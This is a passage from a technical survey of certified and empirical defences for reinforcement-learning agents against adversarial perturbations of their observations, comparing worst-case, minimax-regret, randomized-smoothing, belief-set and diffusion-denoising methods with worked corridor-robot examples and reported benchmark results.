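In general, if the Q-values are correct and every ball contains the true state, the discounted sum of the certificates is a valid limit on the agent's total loss compared with perfect play, even under repeated attacks. This follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard identity by which the total loss equals the expected sum of the losses at each step, discounted in the same way as rewards. But this limit is weak. If every certificate is c, the limit is c/(1 − γ), or about 33 times c when γ is 0.97. An episode of the pedestrian task can't lose more than 1.25, so certificates above 0.0375 at every step would give a limit higher than the largest possible loss. The agent also can't compute the sum in advance, since each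 certificate depends on a reading it has not yet received.

The robot can stall in this way without any attacker. With a budget of 40 centimetres, both spots would stay inside the ball even if the sensor were perfectly accurate, and the robot would wait forever. The Q-value of waiting is calculated as if the robot will act greedily at the next step, but it will apply the worst-case rule again. Something like this may have happened to the robot that fled at a budget of 2.0. In one of Venkatesh and colleagues' experiments, an agent using a worst-case rule ran out of time in most unattacked episodes.

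*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes a related objection to methods that bound Q-values one step at a time. An action that looks safe now may lead to states where the next attack does much more harm. The paper's example is two routes home that are both safe when nobody interferes, but one passes so close to a bomb that a slight deviation is fatal. Ordinary Q-values give no reason to avoid that route, because an agent that sees accurately will not deviate.

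Their own method, WocaR-RL, deals with this during training by learning a different kind of value:

Q_worst(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

A(s′) is the set of actions an attacker could trigger at the next state by choosing what the agent observes there. Liang and colleagues proved that this equation has a single solution, which is the agent's return when the strongest attacker within the budget interferes at every later step. For the robot that keeps waiting, the value of waiting must equal 0.97 times itself, so it must be 0. The detour is still worth 0.9, so a robot using these values would take it.

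Putting such values into CARRL's rule is not straightforward, because they describe one policy, and a new rule for choosing actions creates a new policy with different values. Everett and colleagues leave open how to defend against an attacker who plans several steps ahead.

### The lowest value or the largest regret

Some of CARRL's excessive caution comes from the criterion itself. The worst-case rule compares actions by their lowest values, even if a low value reflects a misfortune that no action could have prevented. An alternative is to compare them by *regret*, the amount an action falls short of the best one in the same state:

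regret(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The *minimax-regret rule* takes the action whose largest regret over the ε-ball is smallest.

In the corridor with a budget of 0.4, the largest regret from going left (A) is 0.6, which occurs when the pedestrian is 0.7 metres from the wall. The largest regret from going right (B) is 0.5, which occurs when he is 1.2 metres away or more, so the minimax-regret rule selects right. The exact worst-case rule does too. The two rules rarely differ on this network. As the budget grows, the worst-case rule switches from left to right at 0.35 and the minimax-regret rule at about 0.37.

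A small change to the example shows how they differ. Suppose there is a door near the left-hand wall, and a pedestrian within 0.9 metres of that wall is about to open the door, which gives the robot a penalty of 0.5 whichever way it goes. At each possible pedestrian position, the difference between going left and going right is the same as before.

| Situation | Lowest value of A / B | Worst-case rule | Largest regret of A / B | Minimax-regret rule |
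|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.4, no door | 0.4 / 0.5 | B | 0.6 / 0.5 | B |
| Budget 0.3, no door | 0.6 / 0.5 | A | 0.3 / 0.5 | A |
| Budget 0.3, with door | 0.1 / 0.3 | B | 0.3 / 0.5 | A |

The door makes the worst-case rule switch to the longer route, though the longer route doesn't avoid the delay. Both actions now have their lowest values when the pedestrian is close to the wall, so the rule in effect picks the best action for that case. Switching gains up to 0.3 if he is there and loses up to 0.5 if he isn't. The door doesn't affect the minimax-regret rule, because the unavoidable delay cancels out of the subtraction. This seems more sensible for a robot in a crowd, where some positions are bad whatever it does. The worst-case rule is still the right one if the owner cares most about keeping the outcome from falling below some level.

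An agent could apply the minimax-regret rule at decision time by bounding the difference in value between each pair of actions over the ball. With 11 actions, that takes 110 bounds instead of 11. Loose bounds can also make this rule choose the wrong action. For the corridor without the door and a budget of 0.4, Fast-Lin gives the correct maximum regret of 0.6 for A, but gives about 1.06 for B when the true value is 0.5. The robot would therefore go left, the same mistake that CARRL makes.

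Over many steps, regret is harder to handle. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call worst-case objectives robust but potentially "extremely conservative", and train agents to keep regret low instead. They define regret as the difference between what a policy earns without an attacker and what it earns with one. Q-learning can't minimise this directly, because it combines the best choice now with the best choices later, and that combination may not minimise the largest regret over an episode. They therefore minimise a substitute, which is the sum, over all steps, of the gap between the reward at the observed state and the lowest reward the same action could earn at any state in the ball.

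Belaire and colleagues define regret by comparing a policy with itself rather than with the best alternative. If an action causes a collision wherever the pedestrian is, its regret is zero, so an agent that minimised only regret could choose it. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their regret-minimising agent can also be too conservative when nobody attacks. To reduce this problem, they train another network to choose, at each step, between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest regret.

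Their results on a highway-driving task suggest that the size of a loss matters more than how often an attack succeeds. All their agents scored about 22 without an attacker. In one illustrative set of timed attacks, only 5% of the attempts changed the action of an agent trained with RADIAL, but its score fell to 4.2. One of the regret-based agents, which had also trained against simulated attackers, still scored 20.1 even though 60% of the attempts changed its action. The regret-based agents learned during training to keep regret low, so their scores do not show what the same criterion would achieve as a decision rule on an unchanged DQN.

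## Smoothing the policy to certify actions and total reward

CARRL's certificate limits how much Q-value the agent can lose in one decision. A robot's owner might instead want proof that the robot will turn the same way whatever the attacker reports, or that it will reach its goal in at least 70% of attempts while someone falsifies its readings. These guarantees differ because an attacker may change the robot's turn without causing any loss, if both turns are equally good, and a robot that always makes the same turn may be making a bad one. A robot that loses little at each step can still fail to reach its goal, like the one that waited forever.

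Randomised smoothing can prove that an action will not change or that an episode will earn at least a stated reward. Researchers first used it on image classifiers. It runs the network on copies of the observation with random noise added and uses only the outputs, so it doesn't need the network's weights or structure. It can therefore handle image networks too large for CARRL's linear bounds.

### Why averaging over noise limits change

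CROP, the certification method of Wu and colleagues, replaces each Q-value with an average:

Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q(s + Δ, a) ], where Δ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every input

The agent takes the action with the highest smoothed value. A small change to the observation hardly affects this average, because the noisy copies of the old and new observations fall in almost the same places. If σ is 50 centimetres and an attacker shifts the pedestrian's reported position by 5 centimetres, the two distributions of noisy positions overlap by 96%, however erratic the network is.

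An exact limit also requires the lowest and highest values the network can output, V_min and V_max. These put every smoothed value on a scale from 0 to 1:

p(a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

Suppose the best action, a left turn, has p = 0.8. The most fragile network with this average outputs its highest value on one side of a straight boundary and its lowest value on the other, with 80% of the noisy copies on the high-value side. The observation is then Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 standard deviations from the boundary, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An attacker who moves the observation a distance d straight towards the boundary lowers the average to Φ(0.84 − d/σ), and no other network with the same average can lose more from a move of that size.

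By the same argument, the second-best action, with scaled value p₂, can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). The two actions cannot change places until d reaches

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where p₁ is the scaled value of the best action. This is the *certified radius*. If the perturbation's ℓ2 size is below r, the smoothed agent's action does not change.

If the network's outputs range from 0 to 1, smoothed values of 0.8 and 0.6 with σ = 0.5 give a radius of 0.25 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.147. If the outputs could range from 0 to 2, the same values would be rescaled to 0.4 and 0.3, and the radius would fall to about 0.068. A few extreme outputs in distant states can therefore shrink the radius in every state. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from states the agent visits, then clip the network's outputs to it. The certificate holds even if the estimated range is too narrow, because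 it applies to the clipped values, which the agent uses to choose actions.

For a given gap between the best two actions, a larger σ gives a larger radius. But a larger σ also averages over more distant states, which usually narrows that gap, so the best σ depends on the network and the task.

In the corridor example, smoothing certifies a much smaller radius than the robot can tolerate, because it ignores the network's structure. The sensor reports the pedestrian 1.1 metres from the left-hand wall, and σ is 0.2 metres. The smoothed values are 0.92 for going left and 0.64 for going right, on a range from −1 to 1.7, so the certified radius is just under 3 centimetres. The smoothed robot would keep going left until the reported distance fell by about 16 centimetres. Smoothing also makes the same choice as the greedy rule. It averages over the pedestrian's possible positions rather than guarding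 against the worst one, so it doesn't take the longer route that the exact worst-case rule chose for a budget of 0.4.

An agent can only estimate the smoothed values by sampling. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies and allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With their settings, the correction lowers the best action's value and raises the second-best action's value, each by 0.012 of the range, which cuts the radius in the first example from 0.147 to 0.128. If the corrected values overlap, there is no certificate. A classifier could then decline to answer, but CROP still takes the action with the highest estimate.

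### From single actions to a whole episode

If the environment is deterministic and the certified radius exceeds ε at every step, an attacker cannot change any of the agent's actions, so the agent earns its usual return. This guarantee fails if the radius is too small at even one step, including a step where the action hardly matters. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius rises as the ball moves towards the agent's paddle and drops sharply once the opponent has missed and the ball has left the screen. An attacker can easily change the agent's action at that point, but the change has little effect on its return.

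Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to step-by-step certificates and bound the total reward directly. Wu and colleagues do the same in the part of CROP that smooths whole episodes. The agent adds a random noise vector to each observation and applies the greedy rule to the result. The return is then a function of all the noise vectors in the episode, and smoothing limits how fast its average can change, just as it does for a Q-value. If an attacker can alter each of H observations by up to ε, the combined change has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√H.

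CROP offers two bounds of this kind. The *expectation bound* takes the average return without an attack and subtracts

√(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H / σ

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.05 and 100 steps, this subtracts 1.6 times the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues themselves consider this bound too loose for practical use.

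The *percentile bound* is more useful. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ )

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. With the same ε and σ, 100 steps give Φ(−2), or about the 2.3rd percentile. If all but the worst 2.3% of unattacked episodes score at least 10, the median score under attack is at least 10.

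At 400 steps, the same settings give Φ(−4), or about the 0.003rd percentile, roughly the worst episode in 30,000. Wu and colleagues sample 10,000 episodes, which is too few to bound a percentile below about 0.03 at 95% confidence. So for each σ, the largest ε they can certify shrinks as episodes get longer.

### Searching every episode an attacker could cause

CROP gets its tightest reward bound from a search. The formula for the certified radius can also compare the best action with the third-best, fourth-best and so on. Each result is the smallest budget at which the attacker might trigger that lower-ranked action, so for any budget ε the search can list every action that might occur in a given state.

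Suppose the radii at the first three steps of an episode are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.08. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can't change any of these actions, but one with a budget of 0.03 might change the second. The search goes back to that step, tries each alternative that the attacker could trigger and computes new radii for the states that follow. The possible episodes form a tree, and the lowest total reward on any branch is the guaranteed reward for that budget. The search then raises the budget to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and repeats. It ends with a list of budgets and the reward guaranteed at each.

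The method needs a deterministic environment because it tries each action in each state only once. If the pedestrian sometimes stops and sometimes walks on, a single trial would miss one outcome. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and its bound covers only one starting state.

The guarantee is also less impressive in a deterministic game. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent in such a game could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so false observations would not affect it. They therefore added randomness to the Atari games in their tests.

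The number of action sequences to search can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A robot choosing among 11 headings at each step has more than 10³¹ possible sequences over 30 steps. Wu and colleagues shortened the search by abandoning branches whose reward already exceeded the lowest total found so far, which is only valid if rewards are never negative. Their searches still took from a few hours to five days for Atari episodes of 200 steps, and they limited the search to 10 steps on cartpole and highway driving.

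Sampling errors also accumulate, because every certificate in the tree has to be right. If each has a 5% chance of error, confidence in the whole search falls below 50% after 14 states that the attacker could affect. Reducing the chance of error to 0.01% per state would largely solve this, but it would increase the allowance for sampling error from 0.012 to 0.021 of the range.

### Which networks earn large certificates

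Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training and defence methods. On the Atari game Freeway, RADIAL, the training method that penalises overlapping bounds, had the largest certified radius at every noise level σ up to 1.0. Its radius at σ = 1.0 was about 1.6, an ℓ2 change equivalent to changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by about five grey levels. The radius of SA-DQN, which penalises changes of action, kept growing with more noise and was above 2.0 at σ = 4.0, with no loss of score.

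Raising the noise level σ barely helped networks with ordinary training and did not help those trained on random noise or attacked frames. Their radii stayed small, and their scores without an attack fell quickly. The best σ for ordinary and noise-trained networks was about 0.1. The proof for smoothing is valid however the network was trained, but the size of the certificate depends on whether the network can still tell good actions from bad ones in noisy images.

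Pong was much harder. A σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost every method, and the tree search could guarantee a reward above zero only when σ and ε were small. The version of SA-DQN trained with a convex relaxation did best. Some methods earned the same score under a PGD attack but had very different certificates.

CARRL did not clearly outperform the other defences on cartpole at high noise levels. Agents trained on attacked observations also tolerated a lot of noise, and RADIAL's guaranteed rewards were sometimes higher. These certificates apply to CARRL with smoothing added, and measure how steady its choices are and how much reward it keeps, which CARRL's own suboptimality bound does not cover.

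### An attacker who reacts to the noise

Wu and colleagues warn that their proofs for whole-episode smoothing do not cover an adaptive attacker. Suppose the robot's random noise makes the pedestrian appear further left than he is, and the robot turns in response. The turn reveals something about the noise, which the attacker can use to choose the next false reading. The usual proof then no longer applies, because it requires the attacked observations, taken together, to follow a shifted copy of the original normal distribution.

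Kumar and colleagues solve this problem. Their attacker has one budget, B, for the whole episode:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ B, where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t

It can choose each change after seeing the states, actions and noisy observations up to that point. To bound the harm it can do, they extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics that identifies the best test for telling two probability distributions apart. The outcome that best separates attacked episodes from unattacked ones is also the one whose probability an attack can lower most, so it gives the worst case for the agent. The argument has four steps:

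1. An attacker gains nothing by acting at random. At least one of its possible random choices does as much harm as the average, so it could always make that choice.
2. In the worst case, the attacker uses its whole budget, because moving the observations further from the truth can only lower the guaranteed probability.
3. The attacker can move its last change one step earlier without affecting the worst case. Given what has happened so far, only the combined size of the last two changes matters, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Repeating this step moves the whole budget to the first observation.
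4. At the first observation, the attacker has no earlier noise to react to, so the ordinary smoothing argument applies.

If an outcome has probability p without an attack, its probability under any such attack is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

For example, if the robot reaches its goal in 95% of noisy episodes, it will reach it in at least 74% when B equals σ, and in at least 36% when B is twice σ. Steps 2 and 3 concern the most fragile combination of game and policy consistent with the observed 95%, so a real attacker would not necessarily do best by using its whole budget on the first reading. Kumar and colleagues construct such a combination, which proves that nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions about the game or the agent.

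The theorem also resolves the doubt about CROP's percentile bound by showing that it holds against adaptive attackers too. An attacker who changes each of H observations by at most ε has a total budget of at most ε√H, and setting B = ε√H in Kumar and colleagues' formula gives the percentile bound.

Kumar and colleagues bound the average score by applying the formula at many thresholds. In cartpole, they estimate the probability that the agent survives for at least 1 step, at least 2 steps and so on up to 200, lower each probability using the formula, and add the results. For other games, they have to allow for sampling error across the whole distribution of scores.

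They tested this method, Policy Smoothing, on four tasks, adding noise during and after training. To evaluate undefended agents fairly, they designed an attack that uses its budget only at steps where a wrong action would do serious harm. On cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score against every attack was higher than the undefended agents' actual score against this one.

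The smoothed agents did much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or their attack was weak. The attacker works out the agent's average response to the noise but can't predict the single random draw the agent acts on.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. The formula is based on a game in which one false reading can ruin everything that follows, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. The budget an attacker needs to do the same damage therefore grows with the square root of the number of points played, and the agent can't increase its noise at the same rate and still see the ball.

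### One budget per step or one per episode

An episode budget of 0.1 allows a single change of 0.1, changes of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, or changes of 0.005 at each of 400 steps. This kind of budget suits an attacker who can interfere only briefly, or who risks discovery with every change. It is also harder to defend against in one respect, because the attacker can use all of it just as the robot is about to pass the pedestrian.

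A faulty sensor can corrupt every observation, so the total perturbation can keep growing as the episode goes on. Everett and colleagues' strongest attack on the pedestrian task shifted two coordinates by up to 23 centimetres each, an ℓ2 change of about 33 centimetres per step. Over 30 steps, the total ℓ2 change is about 1.8 metres. To keep B/σ at 1, the robot would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 metres to the pedestrian's position, and it could then hardly tell which side to pass on. CARRL's per-step budget stays at 23 centimetres per coordinate however long the episode lasts, but its certificate covers only one decision.

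### Bounding the average return with convex optimisation

Kumar and colleagues use thresholds to turn one question about average return into many yes-or-no questions. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds the average in one calculation. It treats an attack as changing the probabilities of episodes from a distribution p to some distribution q. Random noise limits how different q can be from p. ReCePS measures this difference with an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures that includes total variation distance, and finds the lowest average return that any q within the limit could give.

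There are infinitely many such distributions, but the problem has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers, ν and η:

lowest average return = max over ν > 0 and η of ν · ( η − E[ f\*(η + ε_D − J/ν) ] )

J is the return of a random episode without an attack, ε_D is the limit on the divergence, and f\* is a function that depends on the divergence used. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using 1,000 episodes, then estimate the expectation from another 10,000, with an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence. The first sample can be small because any choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, although a poor choice makes the bound looser.

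The choice of divergence matters more. If B equals σ, an attack on the robot that reaches its goal in 95% of noisy episodes can change the distribution by a total variation distance of up to 0.38. A bound that uses only this distance therefore guarantees success in 57% of episodes, compared with 74% for Kumar and colleagues' bound. For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which ignores differences in probability below an adjustable ratio. With the best ratio, it gives the same 74% guarantee. They use total variation for ℓ1 budgets and also adapt the method to attackers who replace some of the agent's actions.

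Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than Policy Smoothing for larger ℓ2 budgets, especially on Freeway, though the difference shrinks as σ grows. They argue that splitting returns into thresholds discards information, but that can only be true when the number of episodes or thresholds is limited. If the exact distribution of returns is known, summing Kumar and colleagues' bounds over all thresholds already gives the best possible result, because a game whose return depends only on the first number in the first observation can reach the bound at every threshold at once. The improvement must therefore come from how the two methods handle limited samples.

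### Risk-averse training and certified reward

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends ReCePS to owners who dislike variable results. It replaces the average return with an exponential utility:

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β below 0

For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. If a policy is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, its average is 0.5, but its utility at β = −0.6 is about 0.43. A more negative β penalises variation more.

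The paper assumes in its proof that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, and cites earlier work to support this. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for any yes-or-no outcome under an ℓ2 budget, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds.

In the experiments, the value of β used to train a policy didn't have to match the value used to evaluate it. On a lunar-landing task, policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained on average return, even when the bound was on average return. The advantage was greatest for large perturbation budgets. Certified bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The same rise and fall occurred on cartpole and a machine-maintenance problem.

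The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine wears out gradually, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the agent can repair it early at a cost of 2 or wait until it fails and pay 5. The best policy is to repair once wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse agent sets the threshold lower, so a worn machine is usually well past it, and a slightly false reading is less likely to delay the repair. If the agent is too risk-averse, it repairs machines that are nearly new, and the extra repairs cost more than they save. CARRL's reward also rose and then fell as its budget grew, but here the caution is trained into the weights, and smoothing only adds the noise that makes a certificate possible.

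*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also trains policies for certification. It aims to maximise the certified radius of the smoothed policies and bounds their return with the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.

### What runs before each action

Most of these certificates describe a finished policy, and their main calculations take place before anyone deploys it. The table compares them with CARRL.

| Method | Before each action | Beforehand |
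|---|---|---|
| CARRL | Bounds on every action's Q-value, which also give the certificate | Nothing |
| CROP, certified radius | Average over many noisy copies, which also gives the radius | Estimate of the network's output range |
| CROP, percentile bound | One noisy copy | 10,000 episodes |
| CROP, tree search | Average over many noisy copies | Search of possible episodes in a simulator |
| Policy Smoothing | One noisy copy | 10,000 episodes |
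| ReCePS | One noisy copy | 11,000 episodes and a small optimisation problem |

With Policy Smoothing or ReCePS, the agent needs only one pass through the network per decision, as it does under the greedy rule. The episodes run in advance take longer. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 cartpole episodes at 0.2 seconds or less each, which took up to about half an hour in total, and 10,000 full games of Pong would have taken more than ten hours.

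Computing a certified radius while the agent is running is slow. On Wu and colleagues' graphics processors, 10,000 passes through an Atari network took between 2 and 9 seconds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel at least 2 metres in that time. The robot could average over fewer copies, but the allowance for sampling error would grow. With 100 copies, the allowance would be 0.12 of the range for each action, which is too much to certify the action in the example with smoothed values of 0.8 and 0.6. The robot could still act on the average, but with no guarantee that an attacker couldn't have changed its choice.

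The bounds on total reward avoid two of CARRL's main assumptions. They use the rewards the agent collects, so they hold even if the network's Q-values are wrong, and they allow the attacker to keep interfering until the episode ends. But they require the episodes run in advance to resemble those the agent will meet in use. If real pedestrians walk faster than the simulated ones, a guarantee of 74% may not hold on the street. Even when it does, it is an average over many episodes and doesn't establish whether the robot's next turn is safe.

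## Estimating the true state before acting: belief sets, denoisers and detectors

CARRL and the smoothed policies choose actions from the latest reading alone. An agent that has watched a pedestrian for two seconds can often locate him more accurately by also using earlier readings, because people don't jump half a metre between readings. The agent can use those readings to shrink the set of states it guards against, or to correct a reading before passing it to the network. Shrinking the set can keep the worst-case rule's guarantee, while corrections usually depend on a trained model or a rule of thumb and come without one.

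### What earlier readings rule out

In the corridor, the sensor reports that the pedestrian is 1.1 metres from the left-hand wall, and a budget of 0.4 allows any distance from 0.7 to 1.5. Suppose the previous reading was 1.4, and he can move at most 0.1 metres between readings. He was between 1.0 and 1.8 metres away at the previous reading, so he must be between 0.9 and 1.9 now. Only distances from 0.9 to 1.5 fit both readings.

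The smaller set changes the decision. Going left (action A) was worth only 0.4 in the worst case, with the pedestrian at 0.7 metres. The smaller set rules out that position, and at 0.9 metres going left is worth 0.8. Going right (B) still has a worst case of 0.5, so the exact worst-case rule switches back to the left. The robot loses nothing by switching, because going left is at least as good as going right at every distance from 0.9 metres upwards. Fast-Lin can prove this by bounding the difference between the two actions, which gives a largest possible loss of 0 over the smaller set, compared with 0.6 over the whole ball.

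The set of true states that are still consistent with the agent's past observations and actions is called its *belief set*. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, update it with two operations. If Mₜ is the set before reading oₜ arrives, and M₀ contains every state, then

Cₜ = Mₜ ∩ (the ε-ball around oₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = { s′ : s′ can follow some state s in Cₜ after action aₜ }

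The first line removes states that are too far from the new reading. The agent then chooses its action by applying the worst-case rule to the remaining set, Cₜ. The second line applies the dynamics to every state in Cₜ, which usually enlarges the set, and the next reading shrinks it again.

Venkatesh and colleagues show by induction that a correct update never discards the true state. M₀ contains the true state because it contains every state. If Mₜ contains the true state sₜ, then sₜ stays in Cₜ, because the attacker must choose a reading within ε of sₜ. The next true state, sₜ₊₁, can follow sₜ after the agent's action, so it is in Mₜ₊₁.

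The proof holds however the attacker chooses the readings, even if the attacker knows exactly how the agent updates its set. But it assumes that the budget and the model of the dynamics are correct. If the pedestrian can move 20 centimetres between readings and the model allows only 10, the update may remove his real position from the set, and the agent will no longer guard against it. An empty set proves that an assumption is false, but an assumption can also be false when the set isn't empty.

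### How small the set becomes

The set shrinks quickly over repeated readings when their errors are random. Suppose the pedestrian is standing still, the robot knows this, and each reading has a random error of up to 40 centimetres in either direction, with every error equally likely. One reading narrows the pedestrian's position to an interval 80 centimetres wide. After nine readings, the interval that fits all of them is 16 centimetres wide on average, because readings with large errors in opposite directions rule out positions at both ends.

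An attacker can avoid this by making the same error every time. Nine identical readings leave the same 80 centimetres as one. Remembering past readings therefore wouldn't have helped the robot that waited forever, because both of the pedestrian's possible spots fitted every reading. Past readings help more when the pedestrian or the robot moves, because the attacker's false readings must then form a possible path.

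On a small grid, an agent can list the states in its belief set. For continuous states, Venkatesh and colleagues keep a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. On the continuous navigation task, the update shifts the box by the agent's move, widens it if a wall might have blocked part of that move, and intersects it with the ball around the next reading. On cartpole, the update passes the ranges through the equations of motion. Replacing an irregular set with a box can only add states, so the box still contains the true state.

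The box made a large difference on the navigation task, where the budget was half the length of a move. The agent with a box earned an average of 1.98 under the attack that reduced the memoryless version to −26.0. Without an attack, it earned 3.67 and the memoryless version earned −0.55. Each version trained its own network with its own kind of set, so some of the gap may come from training.

CARRL's certificate requires only that the set contain the true state, so it would still hold if a box of this kind replaced the ε-ball. Venkatesh and colleagues took the lowest Q-value at 9 points in the box on the navigation task and at 16 on cartpole, rather than computing a lower bound over the whole box. Sampling this way can miss the worst state in the box.

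History doesn't always narrow the belief set enough to be useful. On a 5-by-5 grid where the attacker could move the reported position by one cell, the ball around a reported position contained three to five cells. Even with accurate readings and an exact update, the belief set averaged 3.6 cells. On a map with a bomb near many of the routes, that uncertainty was enough to make the agent run out of time in about 70% of unattacked episodes.

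### Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng built a full training method around the belief set. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The agent commits to a policy π, and the attacker, who knows π and sees the true state, picks the most harmful reading in each state. An ideal policy π\* would satisfy

V(s; π\*, best attack on π\*) ≥ V(s; π, best attack on π) for every state s and every policy π

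where V is the expected return from s. As in the corridor-and-dock example, no memoryless policy may be best from every starting state, so Sun and Zheng look for an approximate solution.

The target for training the Q-values also assumes the worst over the belief set. It is

r + γ · max over a′ of min over m in M of Q(m, a′)

in place of the usual r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Training starts from an ordinary DQN and continues for another million frames under simulated attack. The algorithm needs the true states and rewards during this stage, though not afterwards. When Sun and Zheng trained it on noisy states instead, its score under one attack on their grid world fell from 176 to 56.

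They also bound the loss from pessimism for a version that updates every state exactly and uses the ε-ball as its belief set. The reading is within ε of the true state, and the worst state in the set is within ε of the reading, so the agent plans for a state at most 2ε from the truth. If rewards and transition probabilities change gradually between neighbouring states, the long-run loss compared with unattacked optimal play grows at most in proportion to ε. The bound is useless as a certificate because its constant includes the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 when γ is 0.99, and also grows with the number of states.

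For continuous tasks, Sun and Zheng replaced the exact belief set with a learned one. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, takes the history of observations and actions and produces 30 guesses at the true state, which the agent uses as its belief set. Sun and Zheng trained the network on 30 episodes in which both the agent and the attacker acted randomly. There is no guarantee that any guess is close to the true state, so the induction proof no longer applies.

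They tested this version, BP-DQN, on a 10-by-10 map with walls, a pot of gold worth 200 points and a bomb that subtracts 50. Each step subtracts one point, and an episode ends after 100 steps, so a score of −100 means the agent wandered until time ran out. The attacks in the table could shift the reported position by 0.5 in each coordinate, which is as far as the agent moves in one step.

| Agent | No attack | PGD attack | Learned attacker |
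|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 156.5 | −53 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
| RADIAL | −100 | −96.1 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 177.2 |

The three training-time defences did badly even without an attack. They train the network to behave similarly throughout the ball, which makes little sense when every point in the ball is a real position with its own best move. The difference between methods was less clear under a third attack, where BP-DQN scored 114 and the ordinary DQN scored 98. Each score is an average of only ten episodes, and the standard deviations under that attack were above 110.

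Sun and Zheng then removed parts of the method and compared average scores under the PGD attack. The full method scored 176. An ordinary DQN that acted on a single guess from the belief network scored 45.7, and the worst-case rule over random samples from the ε-ball, with no belief, scored −71. The gap between −71 and 176 agrees with the later comparison of box and ball, but it doesn't perfectly isolate the value of the belief set, because the agent that scored −71 used a network trained with narrow belief sets and then had to act on much wider ones.

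### Restoring images

A belief set is hard to compute for images. One frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 numbers, and a box around it would contain mostly images that no game could produce. Sun and Zheng based a defence on this second fact. In Pong, a white bar on the screen always has a brightness of 236 out of 255. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 15 gives the bar a speckled pattern of values between 221 and 251, which never occurs in the real game. A program with a model of valid frames can remove such a pattern without any information about the attack.

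Sun and Zheng's method, DP-DQN, uses a diffusion model trained on frames from 30 unattacked episodes. At decision time, the model starts from the received frame instead of pure noise and runs only some of the denoising steps. It does this four times, producing four slightly different frames because the process is partly random. The agent then applies the worst-case rule to these four frames.

In 2024 tests, DP-DQN scored 19.7 in Pong under a PGD attack of 15/255, while an ordinary DQN, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL all scored close to −21. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 28.9. WocaR-DQN and RADIAL scored 21.6, but an agent can score about 21 in Freeway by always moving forward, whatever it sees. Without an attack, DP-DQN scored somewhat lower than an ordinary DQN, with 28.8 in Freeway compared with 34.

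The denoiser accounted for nearly all of the agent's robustness in Pong. Under a learned attacker, an ordinary DQN with the denoiser scored 18.8, and adding the worst-case rule and pessimistic training raised this only to 19.3. The worst-case rule without the denoiser scored −21. On the grid world, the agent needed both parts because a false position looks just like a real one, so there is no noise to remove.

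Sun and Zheng describe DP-DQN as independent of the attacker's budget, since one trained policy handled every budget they tried. However, they changed the denoising settings between tests. The standard version ran 10 denoising steps against small attacks and 30 against the largest. A faster version used a different combination of noise and steps for almost every attack in Pong. An agent in use couldn't choose its settings this way, because it wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

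The standard version was also slow, handling 6.6 frames per second in Pong on one graphics card, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. The faster version reached 93 by using a diffusion model that takes fewer, larger steps, which made it somewhat less stable.

These results have not held against later attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2025 that DP-DQN and another diffusion defence, DMBP, scored −14 or lower in Pong when SHIFT attacked every frame. A denoiser moves an image towards the nearest valid one, and SHIFT's false scenes were already close to valid.

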